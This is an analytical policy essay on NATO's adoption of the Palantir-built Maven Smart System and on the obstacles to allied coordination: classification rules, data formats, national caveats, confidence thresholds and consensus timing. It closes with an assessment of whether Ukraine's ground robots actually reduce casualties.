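NATO finalised its contract with Palantir for the Maven AI system on March 25, 2025. DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* reports that the purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, which NATO described as one of the fastest in its history. SHAPE, the supreme commander's headquarters, told Janes (2025) that the allies had agreed to buy from a single supplier without competition and that nine member countries were already using Maven. Another NATO official said that the alliance would demonstrate the software at its 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it there with the other systems.

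Staff at NATO's exercise centre in Stavanger, Norway, learned to use the software that August, according to *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). The deputy commander of the joint force command at Norfolk said the command was due to start integrating it in April or May 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

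Meanwhile, the team was seeking security accreditation, the formal permission to handle classified data on a particular network. CSET reports that this can take 18 months on US networks. NATO Maven received initial accreditation in six months and full approval in a year. In the summer of 2026, David said it had more than 10,000 users.

In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published in November 2026, David said that the generals and admirals supported Maven but some officers of his own rank preferred to stick with PowerPoint. By then, everybody in Allied Command Operations had access to Maven, and NATO planned to extend it to the rest of the organisation.

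### What "full operational capability" certifies

NATO Maven reached what SHAPE calls "full technical operational capability" on June 22, 2026. According to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the NATO Communications and Information Agency confirmed in a letter four days later that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. Because the agency had also bought the system, its letter is not an independent evaluation. A separate body, the NATO Security Accreditation Board, approved Maven for the alliance's classified network, so staff may use it for real missions as well as exercises.

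The declaration is technical, so it covers the software but does not certify that members have connected their national systems, that the data in Maven are correct, or that allied headquarters now coordinate better. Maven could meet the command's requirements even if a dozen governments withheld their radar data. SHAPE also said that the milestone would lead to further implementation at subordinate headquarters.

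### The exercises of 2026

The largest exercise involving Maven that spring, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, ended on May 13 after nine days. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2026) reports that about 8,000 military and civilian staff took part, including representatives from all 32 members. The scenario was set in the Arctic and the High North. Nearly 550 staff used Maven, and the organisers used the system to script events and automate the opposing side's responses.

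This showed that Maven can help a large staff run an exercise, which is a different task from helping a Norwegian and an American headquarters deal with the same crisis. The centre adds that every headquarters in Allied Command Operations now uses Maven to follow the situation and speed up decisions, but it reports no results from that use.

Dynamic Front, an artillery exercise led by the US Army in February 2026, came closer to testing how allies work together. It focused on moving targeting data across national borders, according to Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026). Defense One's *US-NATO exercise rehearses taking out 1,500 targets a day* (2026) covers the same event. The figure of 1,500 targets a day in both titles is easy to misread.

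In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter*, the general said the allies must be able to find, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, while intercepting 600 to 1,200 missiles and long-range drones. Stars and Stripes' *NATO artillery exercise tests cross-border "kill chain" across Europe* (2026) describes the 1,500 as strikes and reports that commanders drew the figures from the war in Ukraine. The figures are planning goals for a future war, so they do not show how many targets participants handled in the exercise.

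At that rate, a new target arrives every 58 seconds, and disclosure could become the bottleneck. Suppose one target in ten depends on information that somebody has to clear for an ally, and each clearance takes ten minutes. The 150 clearances would take 25 hours of work a day, which requires four officers on eight-hour shifts. If each clearance took an hour, the headquarters would need 19 officers. Software that cut the time per case would help a good deal, provided the officers had the authority to approve the releases themselves.

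### The planned network on the eastern flank

The 1,500 targets are part of preparations for a much larger project, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Sword* (2026) describes it as a concept for carrying out NATO's defence plans on land. Stanciuc's *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (2026) describes the plan based on internal documents that the German newspaper BILD obtained. The network would link satellites, reconnaissance drones, radars, ground sensors and cameras from Finland to Romania. If one part failed, another would take over.

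The planners want to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. In October 2026, General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's supreme commander, said the broader strategy was to "block, blunt and break" any attack (Euronews, *NATO commander unveils strategy to thwart any attack*, 2026).

The US Army began putting the initiative into practice in Sword 26, a series of exercises in eight countries from late April to the end of May 2026. The British and French soldiers in Estonia, who could not see each other on their phones, were exercising during the same period.

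Engineers at a US Army laboratory in Wiesbaden, Germany, have built a system called the Data Backbone to close that gap. It carries data from units at the front to headquarters across Europe. Colonel Teddy Kleisner, who oversees technology integration for the US Army in Europe and Africa, said all NATO members had agreed to support it. The engineers have tested it in controlled settings in Romania and Britain.

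Maven runs on NATO's classified network and mainly serves headquarters, whereas the Data Backbone was designed for unclassified data, as Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO’s data-sharing system faces political hurdle* reports. A radar track that Estonia treats as secret therefore cannot go through the Data Backbone to a British soldier nearby.

### The evidence that coordination has improved

The evidence of adoption is strong, but 10,000 people could use Maven every day and still see mostly their own country's data. To show that the software improves coordination, NATO would need to measure how long one ally's detection takes to reach another ally's screen, or how often two allies attack the same target by mistake. It would also need to compare the results with those of similar crews who lack the software. The US Air Force's DASH trials show that such comparisons are feasible, although even the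 multinational DASH-3 trial did not measure how long information took to pass between countries.

*Analysis of Lessons from Exercises STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2025 and STEADFAST DUEL 2025* (2026), by NATO's lessons-learned centre, JALLC, is the closest thing to an official assessment. It reports that SHAPE and US European Command can now work together better, but that information still needs to flow more efficiently between them. It also calls for modernising the structures and procedures of joint targeting.

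The public summary does not attribute the progress to Maven. Steadfast Deterrence 2025 was the first time the two headquarters had trained together at the strategic and operational levels. People who work together for the first time usually learn a lot about each other's procedures, whatever software they use. The full report is classified and may contain measurements.

There is therefore little public evidence that the software improves coordination between allies. The evidence consists of this general finding of progress, accounts by officers who run the programmes, and the experience of Ukraine, which did not have to share its picture among 32 governments. A shared map still very likely works better than photographs in a group chat, but nobody has published how much time it saves or how many mistakes it prevents.

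### Classification rules

In November 2026, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, said that outdated security policies were holding back the alliance's use of AI by limiting what members could share. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) is the source for this remark and cites the newsletter Rapporteur. Sputnik is Russian state media and has an interest in making NATO look dysfunctional, but NATO's own officials have made similar complaints.

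Tom Goffus told Defense One (2025) that the equipment for a NATO cloud to hold classified Ukrainian data was ready, but the alliance had no policy for accrediting it. NATO's security tools protect whole networks, while a cloud needs rules that protect the data wherever they are stored.

Governments could declassify more data. Ukraine did so, but Kleisner says that deciding what to declassify can take weeks, and a drone's position is useless within minutes. So governments would have to decide in advance whether to declassify a whole category, such as all tracks of small drones near the border. Noah Sylvia of the British think tank RUSI doubts that the Data Backbone can do much in a real operation unless governments declassify data.

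Britain is helping to develop the system but says it will not declassify sensitive information just to share it there. This caution is reasonable, because a radar track can reveal the radar's location and range, and each additional recipient is another possible source of leaks. Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, who commands Estonia's forces, wants faster progress and complains that technically feasible projects "always crash into the issue of national rules".

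The other response is to keep the information classified and control access to each item, as Maven's tags do. Vandier presented a plan for a NATO "combat cloud" to the 32 members on November 25, 2026. La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026) reports that he wants it operational in 2027. This approach requires less of governments than declassification, but they still have to trust the system and everyone with access to it.

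### Data in incompatible forms

Even when governments agree to share information, their systems may describe the same thing differently. One might record a drone's altitude as 3,000 feet above sea level, while another uses metres above the ground. The altitude converts to 914 metres, but if the ground there is 200 metres above sea level, the drone is only 714 metres above the ground. A program that converted only the units would place the drone 200 metres too high.

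If each of *n* countries has one system and every pair needs its own connection, the alliance needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, or 496 for 32 members. With one common format, each country needs only one converter, or 32 in total. NATO has long pursued common standards and now has about 2,000 of them, covering equipment and procedures as well as data. Lubecke said an earlier effort to connect allied networks, which grew out of the war in Afghanistan, had made slow, difficult progress over a decade.

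According to The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official responsible for digital strategy, suggests that AI could eventually translate between national standards. The alliance would then need to invest less in agreeing on each one. This would spare governments years of negotiation, but an automatic converter can make errors like the altitude mistake, and somebody would have to retest it whenever a country changed its software.

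Allies with compatible data can still get incompatible advice from their AI systems. Finabel's *One more challenge to EU unity?* points out that the current rules cover connections and data protection but not how different countries' systems reach their recommendations. For example, two allies might track the same three drones. If one system ranks them by time to impact and the other by the value of what they threaten, both might recommend shooting at the same drone and leaving another for the ally to shoot.

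### Dependence on American vendors

Palantir's role has made NATO Maven controversial in Europe. In June 2026, AFCEA reported that the Dutch House of Representatives had called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. France was testing its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of the French Army staff, questioned whether France should "adopt Maven blindly".

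These governments want "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country can run and maintain without another country's permission. CSET links the demand to political opposition to American vendors and to uncertainty about US support for allies. It adds that recent US government actions against the AI company Anthropic have increased doubts about whether American suppliers are reliable. According to TNW's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, US Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to use the July 2026 summit partly to reassure allies about their access to American models.

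NATO replies that it already has sovereignty over Maven. David says the alliance owns the data, keeps them on its own servers and controls every software update. A Palantir representative told AFCEA that NATO owns the software too. Maven can run models from different suppliers, including France's Mistral, and companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected their products to it.

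This reply deals well with the fear that Palantir might take or sell the data, but less well with the fear of depending on the company. Finabel's *European Defence AI* judges dependence by control over access, the ability to maintain and adapt a system, and whether credible alternatives exist. NATO Maven does well on access. NATO staff can build their own applications, but Palantir's engineers still supply the underlying software, and moving 10,000 users and all their connections to a replacement would take time.

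The Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) argues that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States, partly because Washington increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans put more weight on safety and accountability. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) agrees that Europe relies too heavily on American data-sharing infrastructure, but considers a NATO-wide approach the only viable one for now. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that NATO's and the EU's systems could diverge without anybody managing the process, which could leave the allies less ready in a crisis.

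Buying European would therefore reduce one risk but could increase another. How much the second risk grew would depend on whether the new systems used the same labels and data formats as Maven. The American and Italian soldiers with identical phones and software found that a common supplier is not enough to make sharing work. If governments agree on the formats and on what they will release, Arcadia and Maven could exchange data despite having different vendors.

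## How allies agree to act at speed

Even if a British officer and an Estonian officer see the same drone on the same map, someone still needs the authority to order a shot at it. The two countries may also have different laws on when their forces can fire, and different views on how sure an officer must be that the drone is hostile.

The law differs even among close allies. Most European members of NATO have ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on targeting, but the United States has not. Governments can also disagree about whether a lawful strike is wise. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could strike lawfully, and a separate policy adviser considers whether they should. There is no fixed rule for deciding the policy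 question. A lawful strike might anger a third country whose support the allies need for a peace settlement, or divide the allies themselves.

### National caveats

National caveats, the limits governments place on their own forces, vary widely. In Afghanistan, some allies restricted where their troops could go and which weapons they could use. *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* (Tidey, 2025) describes another common caveat, which requires the senior national officer to get permission from home before joining any new operation. In air defence, one country may let its pilots fire based on a radar reading, while another requires them to see the object first. In a hypothetical example from RFE/RL (2025), Italian jets on a NATO mission over Poland would need approval from Rome before shooting down a drone.

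At a 2006 summit in Riga, NATO leaders discussed reducing the caveats that governments place on the use of their forces, with little result. The subject came up again in September 2025, when nearly 20 drones entered Polish airspace. Secretary General Mark Rutte said the following month that caveats "are holding us back", although NATO officials said they had caused no problem over Poland. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) said governments keep control of these decisions because their citizens may die or kill as a result. He thought it far-fetched that caveats would soon disappear.

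Commanders therefore have to plan around these caveats. According to CSET, coalition staffs have tracked them in "enormous spreadsheets". Decision support software could instead attach each caveat to the unit it covers and check it whenever a planner looks for a way to strike a target. In the invented example below, the target is a missile launcher that will probably move within 40 minutes.

| Aircraft | Flight time | Caveat | Earliest strike |
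|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 minutes | Needs approval from home before take-off, which takes 45 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Country B | 15 minutes | May not attack ground targets | Unavailable |
| Country C | 20 minutes | Pilot must see the target, which takes 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Country D | 35 minutes | None | 35 minutes |

A planner who looked only at the map would choose country A, whose aircraft are nearest, and would miss the launcher. If the database includes the caveats, the software can rank country C first. A careful officer with a spreadsheet would reach the same answer, but more slowly.

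The software can only check the rules that governments have supplied, and governments keep many of their rules secret. A person must also interpret caveats such as "only in self-defence", and the software does not shorten country A's 45 minutes. But software is well suited to making limits clearer, and Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, told Politico in *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025) that air defence requires "greater clarity" about them.

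### Lin-Greenberg's warning and what has happened since

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI would strain alliances by leaving less time for consultation, dividing members who had the technology from those who lacked it, and giving adversaries new ways to sow mistrust.

To illustrate the loss of time, he imagined a crisis in which software detects that a rival is preparing to move mobile missile launchers out of their garrison. The launchers will be much harder to find once they disperse, so governments that disagree about how to respond have little time to argue.

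Allies have faced threats that left little time for consultation, mainly because of the speed of drones and fast jets rather than AI. Lauterbach (2026), in a student essay on the Polish incident, writes that jets were in the air within minutes, while Poland invoked Article 4, the treaty clause on consultation, within eleven hours. Later that month, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent twelve minutes in Estonian airspace.

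Lin-Greenberg's concern about unequal capability drew on the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many allies had few precision weapons and a handful of countries had to carry out most of the campaign. He feared that AI would again create "haves" and "have-nots". NATO Maven has narrowed that gap in allied headquarters, where staff from different countries use the same software. The Strategist suggests that AI may become the "connective tissue" of multinational forces, despite their national caveats and different procedures.

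Other inequalities have become more important. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* warns that common standards could bring dependence on American software. Governments also differ in how they are willing to use AI. The German Marshall Fund (2026) reports that the United States, Israel and Ukraine use it across military operations, including for targeting, while European allies have generally been more restrained. If governments codify conflicting standards, systems that work together may become harder to build. Lin-Greenberg anticipated part of this, citing a survey in which 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans.

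The evidence is thinnest on mistrust. Lin-Greenberg described fake videos in which a commander gives false orders or a president questions the alliance, and warned that an adversary could corrupt data in the least protected country and mislead every ally that used it. SETA's *NATO in the Technopolar World* (2026) still lists deepfakes among the challenges facing NATO. The Atlantic Council, however, argues that military AI does not create fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. Interference could do more damage once allied operations depend on the software. Governments can also lose trust in one another without any forgery, as the allies' doubts about American support show.

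### How sure is sure enough?

Allies with the same data and software may still act differently. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) reports that NATO officials at Sigonella, an air base in Sicily, acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems. She imagines an exercise in which two allied teams receive the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the software recommends it, and the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. The allies lose time, send aircraft to look at the same place twice and waste fuel.

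In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Burak Oktenli (2026), an independent researcher in Washington, argues that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. NATO's principles of responsible use require a member's systems to be lawful, accountable and governable, among other things. They do not settle whose rule prevails when two allies' systems work together and one ally requires a person to authorise each attack while the other allows autonomous attacks within a pre-approved area.

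Suppose software identifies a vehicle as an enemy launcher with 85 percent confidence. One ally requires at least 80 percent before it will strike, and another requires 90. If the scores are accurate, 15 out of 100 such identifications will be wrong, an error rate that only the first ally accepts.

If the commander applies the 80 percent rule, the stricter ally takes part in a strike its own rules forbid. Under the 90 percent rule, the other ally has to hold fire against a target it considers confirmed. The commander could instead apply the rule of whichever country owns the aircraft, but if the stricter ally supplied the radar track, it has still helped carry out the strike. Oktenli writes that responsibility could fall on the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors supplied the data, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. He points out that nobody has chosen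 between them in advance.

The stricter rule can also determine how long the decision takes. Suppose the software needs one minute to produce its recommendation. The first ally approves it in two minutes, while the second sends a drone for another look, which takes 15 minutes and raises the score to 92 percent. If both allies start at the same time, they can fire after 1 + 15 = 16 minutes. Software that worked ten times faster would reduce this to 15.1 minutes, a saving of about 6 percent. If both allies accepted 80 percent, they could fire after three minutes, but they would make more mistakes.

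An 85 percent confidence score from one country's software may be less reliable than the same score from another's, so agreeing on one number would not be enough. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* reports a scenario from a NATO official named Lynch, in which two members train models on different images and send the same commander conflicting reports, leaving the commander no clear basis for choosing between them. Kreps proposes that allies agree on confidence bands. High confidence could authorise immediate action, medium confidence would require human review, and low confidence would require more information. She also proposes exercises that give several units identical data and compare their responses, to show whether they apply the bands in the same way.

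One objection to Oktenli is that the commander of a multinational force can decide which rule applies. He replies that autonomous systems are meant to act faster than a commander can deliberate. This is convincing for an automatic sequence that lasts seconds, but less so for the launcher, where the allies have several minutes and the commander could have settled the rule before the mission.

Oktenli's evidence of disagreement between governments also mostly concerns autonomous weapons. He contrasts US policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", with the 2021 coalition agreement of a German government that left office in 2025, which rejected lethal weapons operating entirely without human control. With decision support, an identifiable person approves each strike, so responsibility is easier to trace, at least if that person does more than defer to the number on the screen.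 Oktenli says the gap has not yet caused a live crisis.

### The arithmetic of consensus

When NATO responds to a single drone, only a few parties usually have to agree, such as the country the drone is flying over, the country that owns the jet and the NATO command. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, told Defense One that the decision may rest with the pilot or go up to the supreme commander, depending on the threat. All 32 governments have to agree on larger questions, such as whether to start an operation and when its forces may fire (the rules of engagement).

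When every member must agree, the decision takes as long as the slowest answer. If government *i* needs a time *T*ᵢ, the alliance needs

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*₃₂).

If 31 governments answer in 20 minutes and the last one needs five hours, the alliance takes five hours to decide. Software that helped the 31 answer in two minutes would not speed up the decision.

Even when each government usually answers quickly, at least one is likely to be late. If each of *n* governments independently has a 95 percent chance of answering within an hour, the chance that they all do is 0.95ⁿ.

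| Governments that must answer | Chance that all answer within an hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 32 | 19% |

Each of the 32 governments would need about a 99.8 percent chance of answering within the hour for there to be a 95 percent chance that all of them do. This calculation counts any answer, including a refusal.

Treating each government's decision as independent is a simplification, because governments read the same intelligence, call one another and often wait to see what the largest members do. If they all moved together perfectly, the chance would be 95 percent instead of 19. But they could also all be late together, for instance if an attack came at three in the morning in most of Europe or a network failed. The 95 percent chance for each country is itself invented, and the real figure would probably be lower for a country whose constitution requires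 a parliamentary vote.

Under NATO's silence procedure, silence counts as consent, so a government that is slow to respond no longer holds up the others. A single objection still does. If each of the 32 governments independently had a 2 percent chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.98³², or about 52 percent. A short deadline also makes it more likely that a government has consented to something its ministers have not read.

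### Authority delegated in advance

Governments can avoid consulting in the middle of a crisis by deciding beforehand what a commander may do, as NATO did during the Cold War. Lin-Greenberg recounts that, before 1978, analysts expected the Warsaw Pact to need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which gave the allies a week to choose a response. As the Soviet bloc's forces improved, the estimate fell to 14 days and the time for a decision to four days. NATO therefore gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures when there was no time for political approval, improved its communications, and held more exercises on alerts and mobilisation.

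A missile in flight leaves no time for 32 governments to consult. When NATO developed its ballistic missile defences, it therefore considered letting commanders decide whether to intercept under rules agreed in advance. The supreme commander has authority over NATO's whole air and missile defence network, which links national radars and weapons.

The allies have recently extended this approach to the Baltic states, where their fighters have patrolled since 2004. Under the old mission, air policing, pilots intercepted intruders and escorted them away. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, the allies agreed to turn the patrols into an air defence mission with authority to destroy objects that threaten Baltic airspace, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, published by NATO's air power centre, JAPCC, describes air policing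 as law enforcement and air defence as warfighting.

Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* describes how authority to fire will pass from the supreme commander, through an air operations centre at Uedem in Germany, to the pilot. Estonia's defence minister said that once a threat has been identified and danger to people below ruled out, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". Countries may still limit how their own jets are used, so pilots from different countries may follow different rules.

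The patrols had opened fire only twice in 22 years, both times shortly before the summit. A Romanian F-16 shot down a stray drone over Estonia on May 19, and a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia on June 8. Latvia's defence minister said NATO's command made the decision in the Latvian case. The allies could therefore already act in time against at least some drones. The new mandate makes this exception the normal procedure.

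Another proposal, which DroneXL (2026) described in June, went beyond the Baltic. It would let General Grynkewich, the supreme commander, move air defences around the alliance and set alert levels without first getting formal approval from individual capitals. By mid-September, the top US Air Force officer in Europe was putting a new NATO air defence plan into effect (Altman, 2026).

The drawback of delegation is that governments no longer judge each case. Großwald observes that if a pilot misidentifies an aircraft over Vilnius, NATO's military command will now be responsible instead of a national government. Lithuanian voters, who can remove their own government over such a mistake, have no vote on who commands NATO. Lin-Greenberg warned that junior commanders might use force in ways that governments did not want, and that delegation would give adversaries more opportunities for deception,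 since an enemy who can fool one officer no longer has to fool the governments as well.

Software complicates the delegation of authority because it may change afterwards. Suppose governments let commanders fire on drones that a model identifies as hostile with at least 90 percent confidence. If the developers later retrain the model, the same rule may cover different objects without any government having voted on the change. An Australian National University report, *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), raises the related concern that opaque algorithms may weaken the democratic legitimacy of decisions to use force. A minister will struggle to defend a strike in parliament if nobody can explain why the software recommended it.

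### Standing plans and smaller coalitions

Under a standing defence plan, governments agree in peacetime which forces will respond to a type of attack and what they may do, and the commander carries out the plan when the attack comes. NATO launched its Eastern Sentry operation on September 12, 2025, within days of the drones entering Poland. Lauterbach attributes the speed partly to existing air and missile defence plans, under which the North Atlantic Council could give the supreme commander authority to carry out the operation.

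Plans that allies agree in advance work best when events resemble what the planners expected. A plan for a missile attack may be little help when a damaged drone drifts across a border by accident. Governments also approve these plans, possibly years ahead, before anyone knows which opponent, weapons and civilians they will involve.

The other way to save time is to act with fewer countries. More than three dozen countries joined the US-led "coalition of the willing" in Iraq in 2003, although NATO's members disagreed about the invasion. In the consensus example, a coalition of five has a 77 percent chance of getting every answer within an hour, four times the chance for the whole alliance. A country can also act alone. Poland has said it will shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission.

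Allies outside the coalition lose their say in its decisions but may still suffer the consequences. If Russia retaliated against one member, the others would have to decide whether to defend it under Article 5. Loss warned that if a country shoots without coordinating, its allies may disagree, which would damage the cohesion that protects it. Lin-Greenberg expected AI to cause more trouble in temporary coalitions, which often lack permanent institutions and agreed procedures, than in NATO.

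### Does slow consent restrain or invite?

An opponent who knows that the allies need six hours to agree can plan an operation that takes three. Governments would then have to decide whether to reverse what had already happened, which is usually more dangerous and harder to agree on than stopping it would have been. For this reason, Großwald's *NATO's Sentry Triad* argues that permanent air defences deter only if governments have settled in advance who may fire. It gives the example of a Russian drone that hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, in May 2026 and injured civilians. But Romania can order its own forces to fire over its own territory, so a lack of allied consent may not have been the obstacle.

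An opponent can also exploit differences between allies' rules. Oktenli argues in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* that adversaries can divide an alliance where its members' authority does not match. For example, an opponent might send drones through the sector that the ally with the strictest caveats is patrolling that month.

Those who defend slower decisions worry more about a misunderstanding than a planned attack. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, on Australia's armed forces, warns that in a crisis rapid alerts can build momentum faster than diplomacy can absorb it, forcing leaders to decide on military readiness before they have the full intelligence picture. It recommends building in points where the software must wait for human review. Peter Bovet Emanuel, quoted in TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield*,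 similarly argues that people must at some point deliberately slow the pace, or there will be room only for ever faster decisions.

The twelve-minute flight over Estonia can support either view. Estonia's foreign minister said his country had sought the new air defence mission ever since. But the Russian fighters left without anyone firing, and shooting down a crewed aircraft could have started a much more serious confrontation. Rutte rejected calls for allies to systematically shoot down Russian planes. He said allies should be "absolutely convinced" that a plane is a threat before they use force, and should otherwise guide it out of their airspace.

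Rutte's caution is compatible with his complaint about caveats, because getting permission and identifying a threat are separate tasks. If an aircraft will be overhead for twelve minutes and a call to the capital takes eight, the pilot must either identify it within four minutes or call without being sure. A pilot who already has authority can use all twelve minutes to check. Delegating authority can therefore make a mistake less likely, provided the pilot uses the time. But the call has some value too, since officials in the capital may know something the pilot does not, such as that Moscow has just reported a navigation failure.

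The case for delegating is strongest for shooting down drones over allied territory, where waiting may lead to deaths and a mistaken shot at an uncrewed aircraft kills nobody aboard. It is much weaker for a strike on a launch site inside Russia, which could bring all 32 members into a war. Unless another launch is imminent, the allies lose little by taking a few hours to decide on such a strike.

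## Whether unmanned systems reduce casualties

Advocates also claim that unmanned systems save soldiers' lives. The claim is strongest for the side using them, whose soldiers no longer have to make some of their most dangerous trips. It does not extend to the opponent's soldiers, whom many of these systems are built to kill. The record for civilians is mixed.

### How a machine takes a soldier's place

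The best recent evidence comes from Ukraine, and much of it concerns supply. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how ammunition, water and batteries reach the front. Trucks take them to distribution points in the rear. Troops then move them onto pickups, then motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry them on foot through an area that Russian drones watch constantly. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. An unmanned ground vehicle, or ground robot, can cover the last stretch instead, so if a mine or drone destroys it, the unit loses a machine and its load rather than soldiers.

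Ukrainian forces also use robots to evacuate wounded soldiers. In March 2026, commanders near Pokrovsk judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot to fetch a casualty. It travelled about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours. A drone hit the robot, which briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived. Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to retrieve him, and the seventh brought him back.

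The robots made possible a rescue that nobody would otherwise have attempted, and they probably saved one life rather than 25. The higher figure includes the 24 people who might have died if four-person teams had made those six failed attempts, but commanders would hardly have sent a second team after losing the first.

Unmanned systems also scout and attack. Aerial drones find targets and correct artillery fire, work that would otherwise require observers close to the enemy. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a ground robot with a machine gun on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of coast that Ukrainian commandos had raided in person two years earlier. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports a larger assault, which Russian drones defeated. Such attacks are still unusual. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of ground-robot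 tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat.

Most of the protection unmanned systems offer comes from distance rather than AI, because an operator can drive a robot by remote control without any decision support. AI may help a robot finish its trip after losing its radio link. But Walsh and Schulzke (2015) point out in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* that more autonomous aircraft cannot give extra protection to pilots who already sit far from the battlefield.

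### What Ukraine's mission counts measure

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes monthly totals of ground-robot missions. The table combines figures from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 2,900 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| August 2026 | 25,136 |
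| November 2026 | 31,769 |

The total for January to November 2026 was 203,019. These are official claims, but units log each mission in DELTA, the military's digital map system, and specialists from Brave1, a defence innovation body, verify the result. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) explains that the system then awards the unit "e-points". Units can spend these on equipment, and by the time of the ministry's *Machines instead of people* (2026) they had used them to order almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of robots that year. Verification should catch invented missions, but the points give units a good reason to report missions they previously didn't bother to record.

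Some of the recorded growth in ground robot missions may reflect more complete reporting. According to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, the number of units reporting missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months. If those figures refer to January and May, each unit reported about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, so the whole increase came from additional units. Many of them had probably just received their first robots, in which case the growth was real, but the totals don't show how many were already using robots and had only started reporting.

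Mission counts don't show how many soldiers the robots replaced. The ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) describes each mission as representing lives "potentially saved". A robot carries 200 to 300 kilograms. If a soldier can carry 25 kilograms, a 250-kilogram load replaces ten trips on foot. But it replaces only one drive by perhaps two people if a pickup would have taken the load, and no trips at all if the unit would have gone without.

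The 3rd Assault Brigade's figures suggest that all of these happen. Its robots delivered 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month one year later. Carrying 300 tons by hand, 25 kilograms at a time, would take 12,000 trips a month, or 400 a day. Troops can hardly have made that many trips before the robots arrived, so it must be that vehicles carried part of the load or that the robots now deliver supplies the troops used to do without.

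The share of tasks done by robots is better evidence that they are replacing people than the total number, because it shows how much work is left for people. Bidochko reports that robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries in Ukraine's 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, and that the 3rd Assault Brigade uses them for all its battlefield evacuations. These figures come from the units themselves. Both units also specialise in robots or have a battalion that does, so the rest of the army probably relies on robots less.

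The protection also lasts only as long as the supply of robots. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that these losses are forcing Russia to put troops and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. The 4,000 figure is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally shows only 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022. One count may include damaged machines and the other only destroyed ones. Ukraine signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots in the first part of 2026, nearly double the total for 2025.

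### Missions multiplied by risk

Even if robots make each mission safer, an army can lose more people than before, because it may carry out more missions. Total losses are

*L* = *M* × *r*,

where *M* is the number of missions and *r* is the average number of casualties per mission.

Suppose a brigade makes 1,000 supply trips a month and suffers five casualties per 100 trips, or 50 in total. It then buys robots for the most dangerous stretches of road, which cuts the rate by 60 percent, to two casualties per 100 trips. If it still makes 1,000 trips, it suffers 20 casualties. But if its commanders triple the number of trips because they are safer, and supply more distant positions, it suffers 60 casualties, 20 percent more than before it had the robots.

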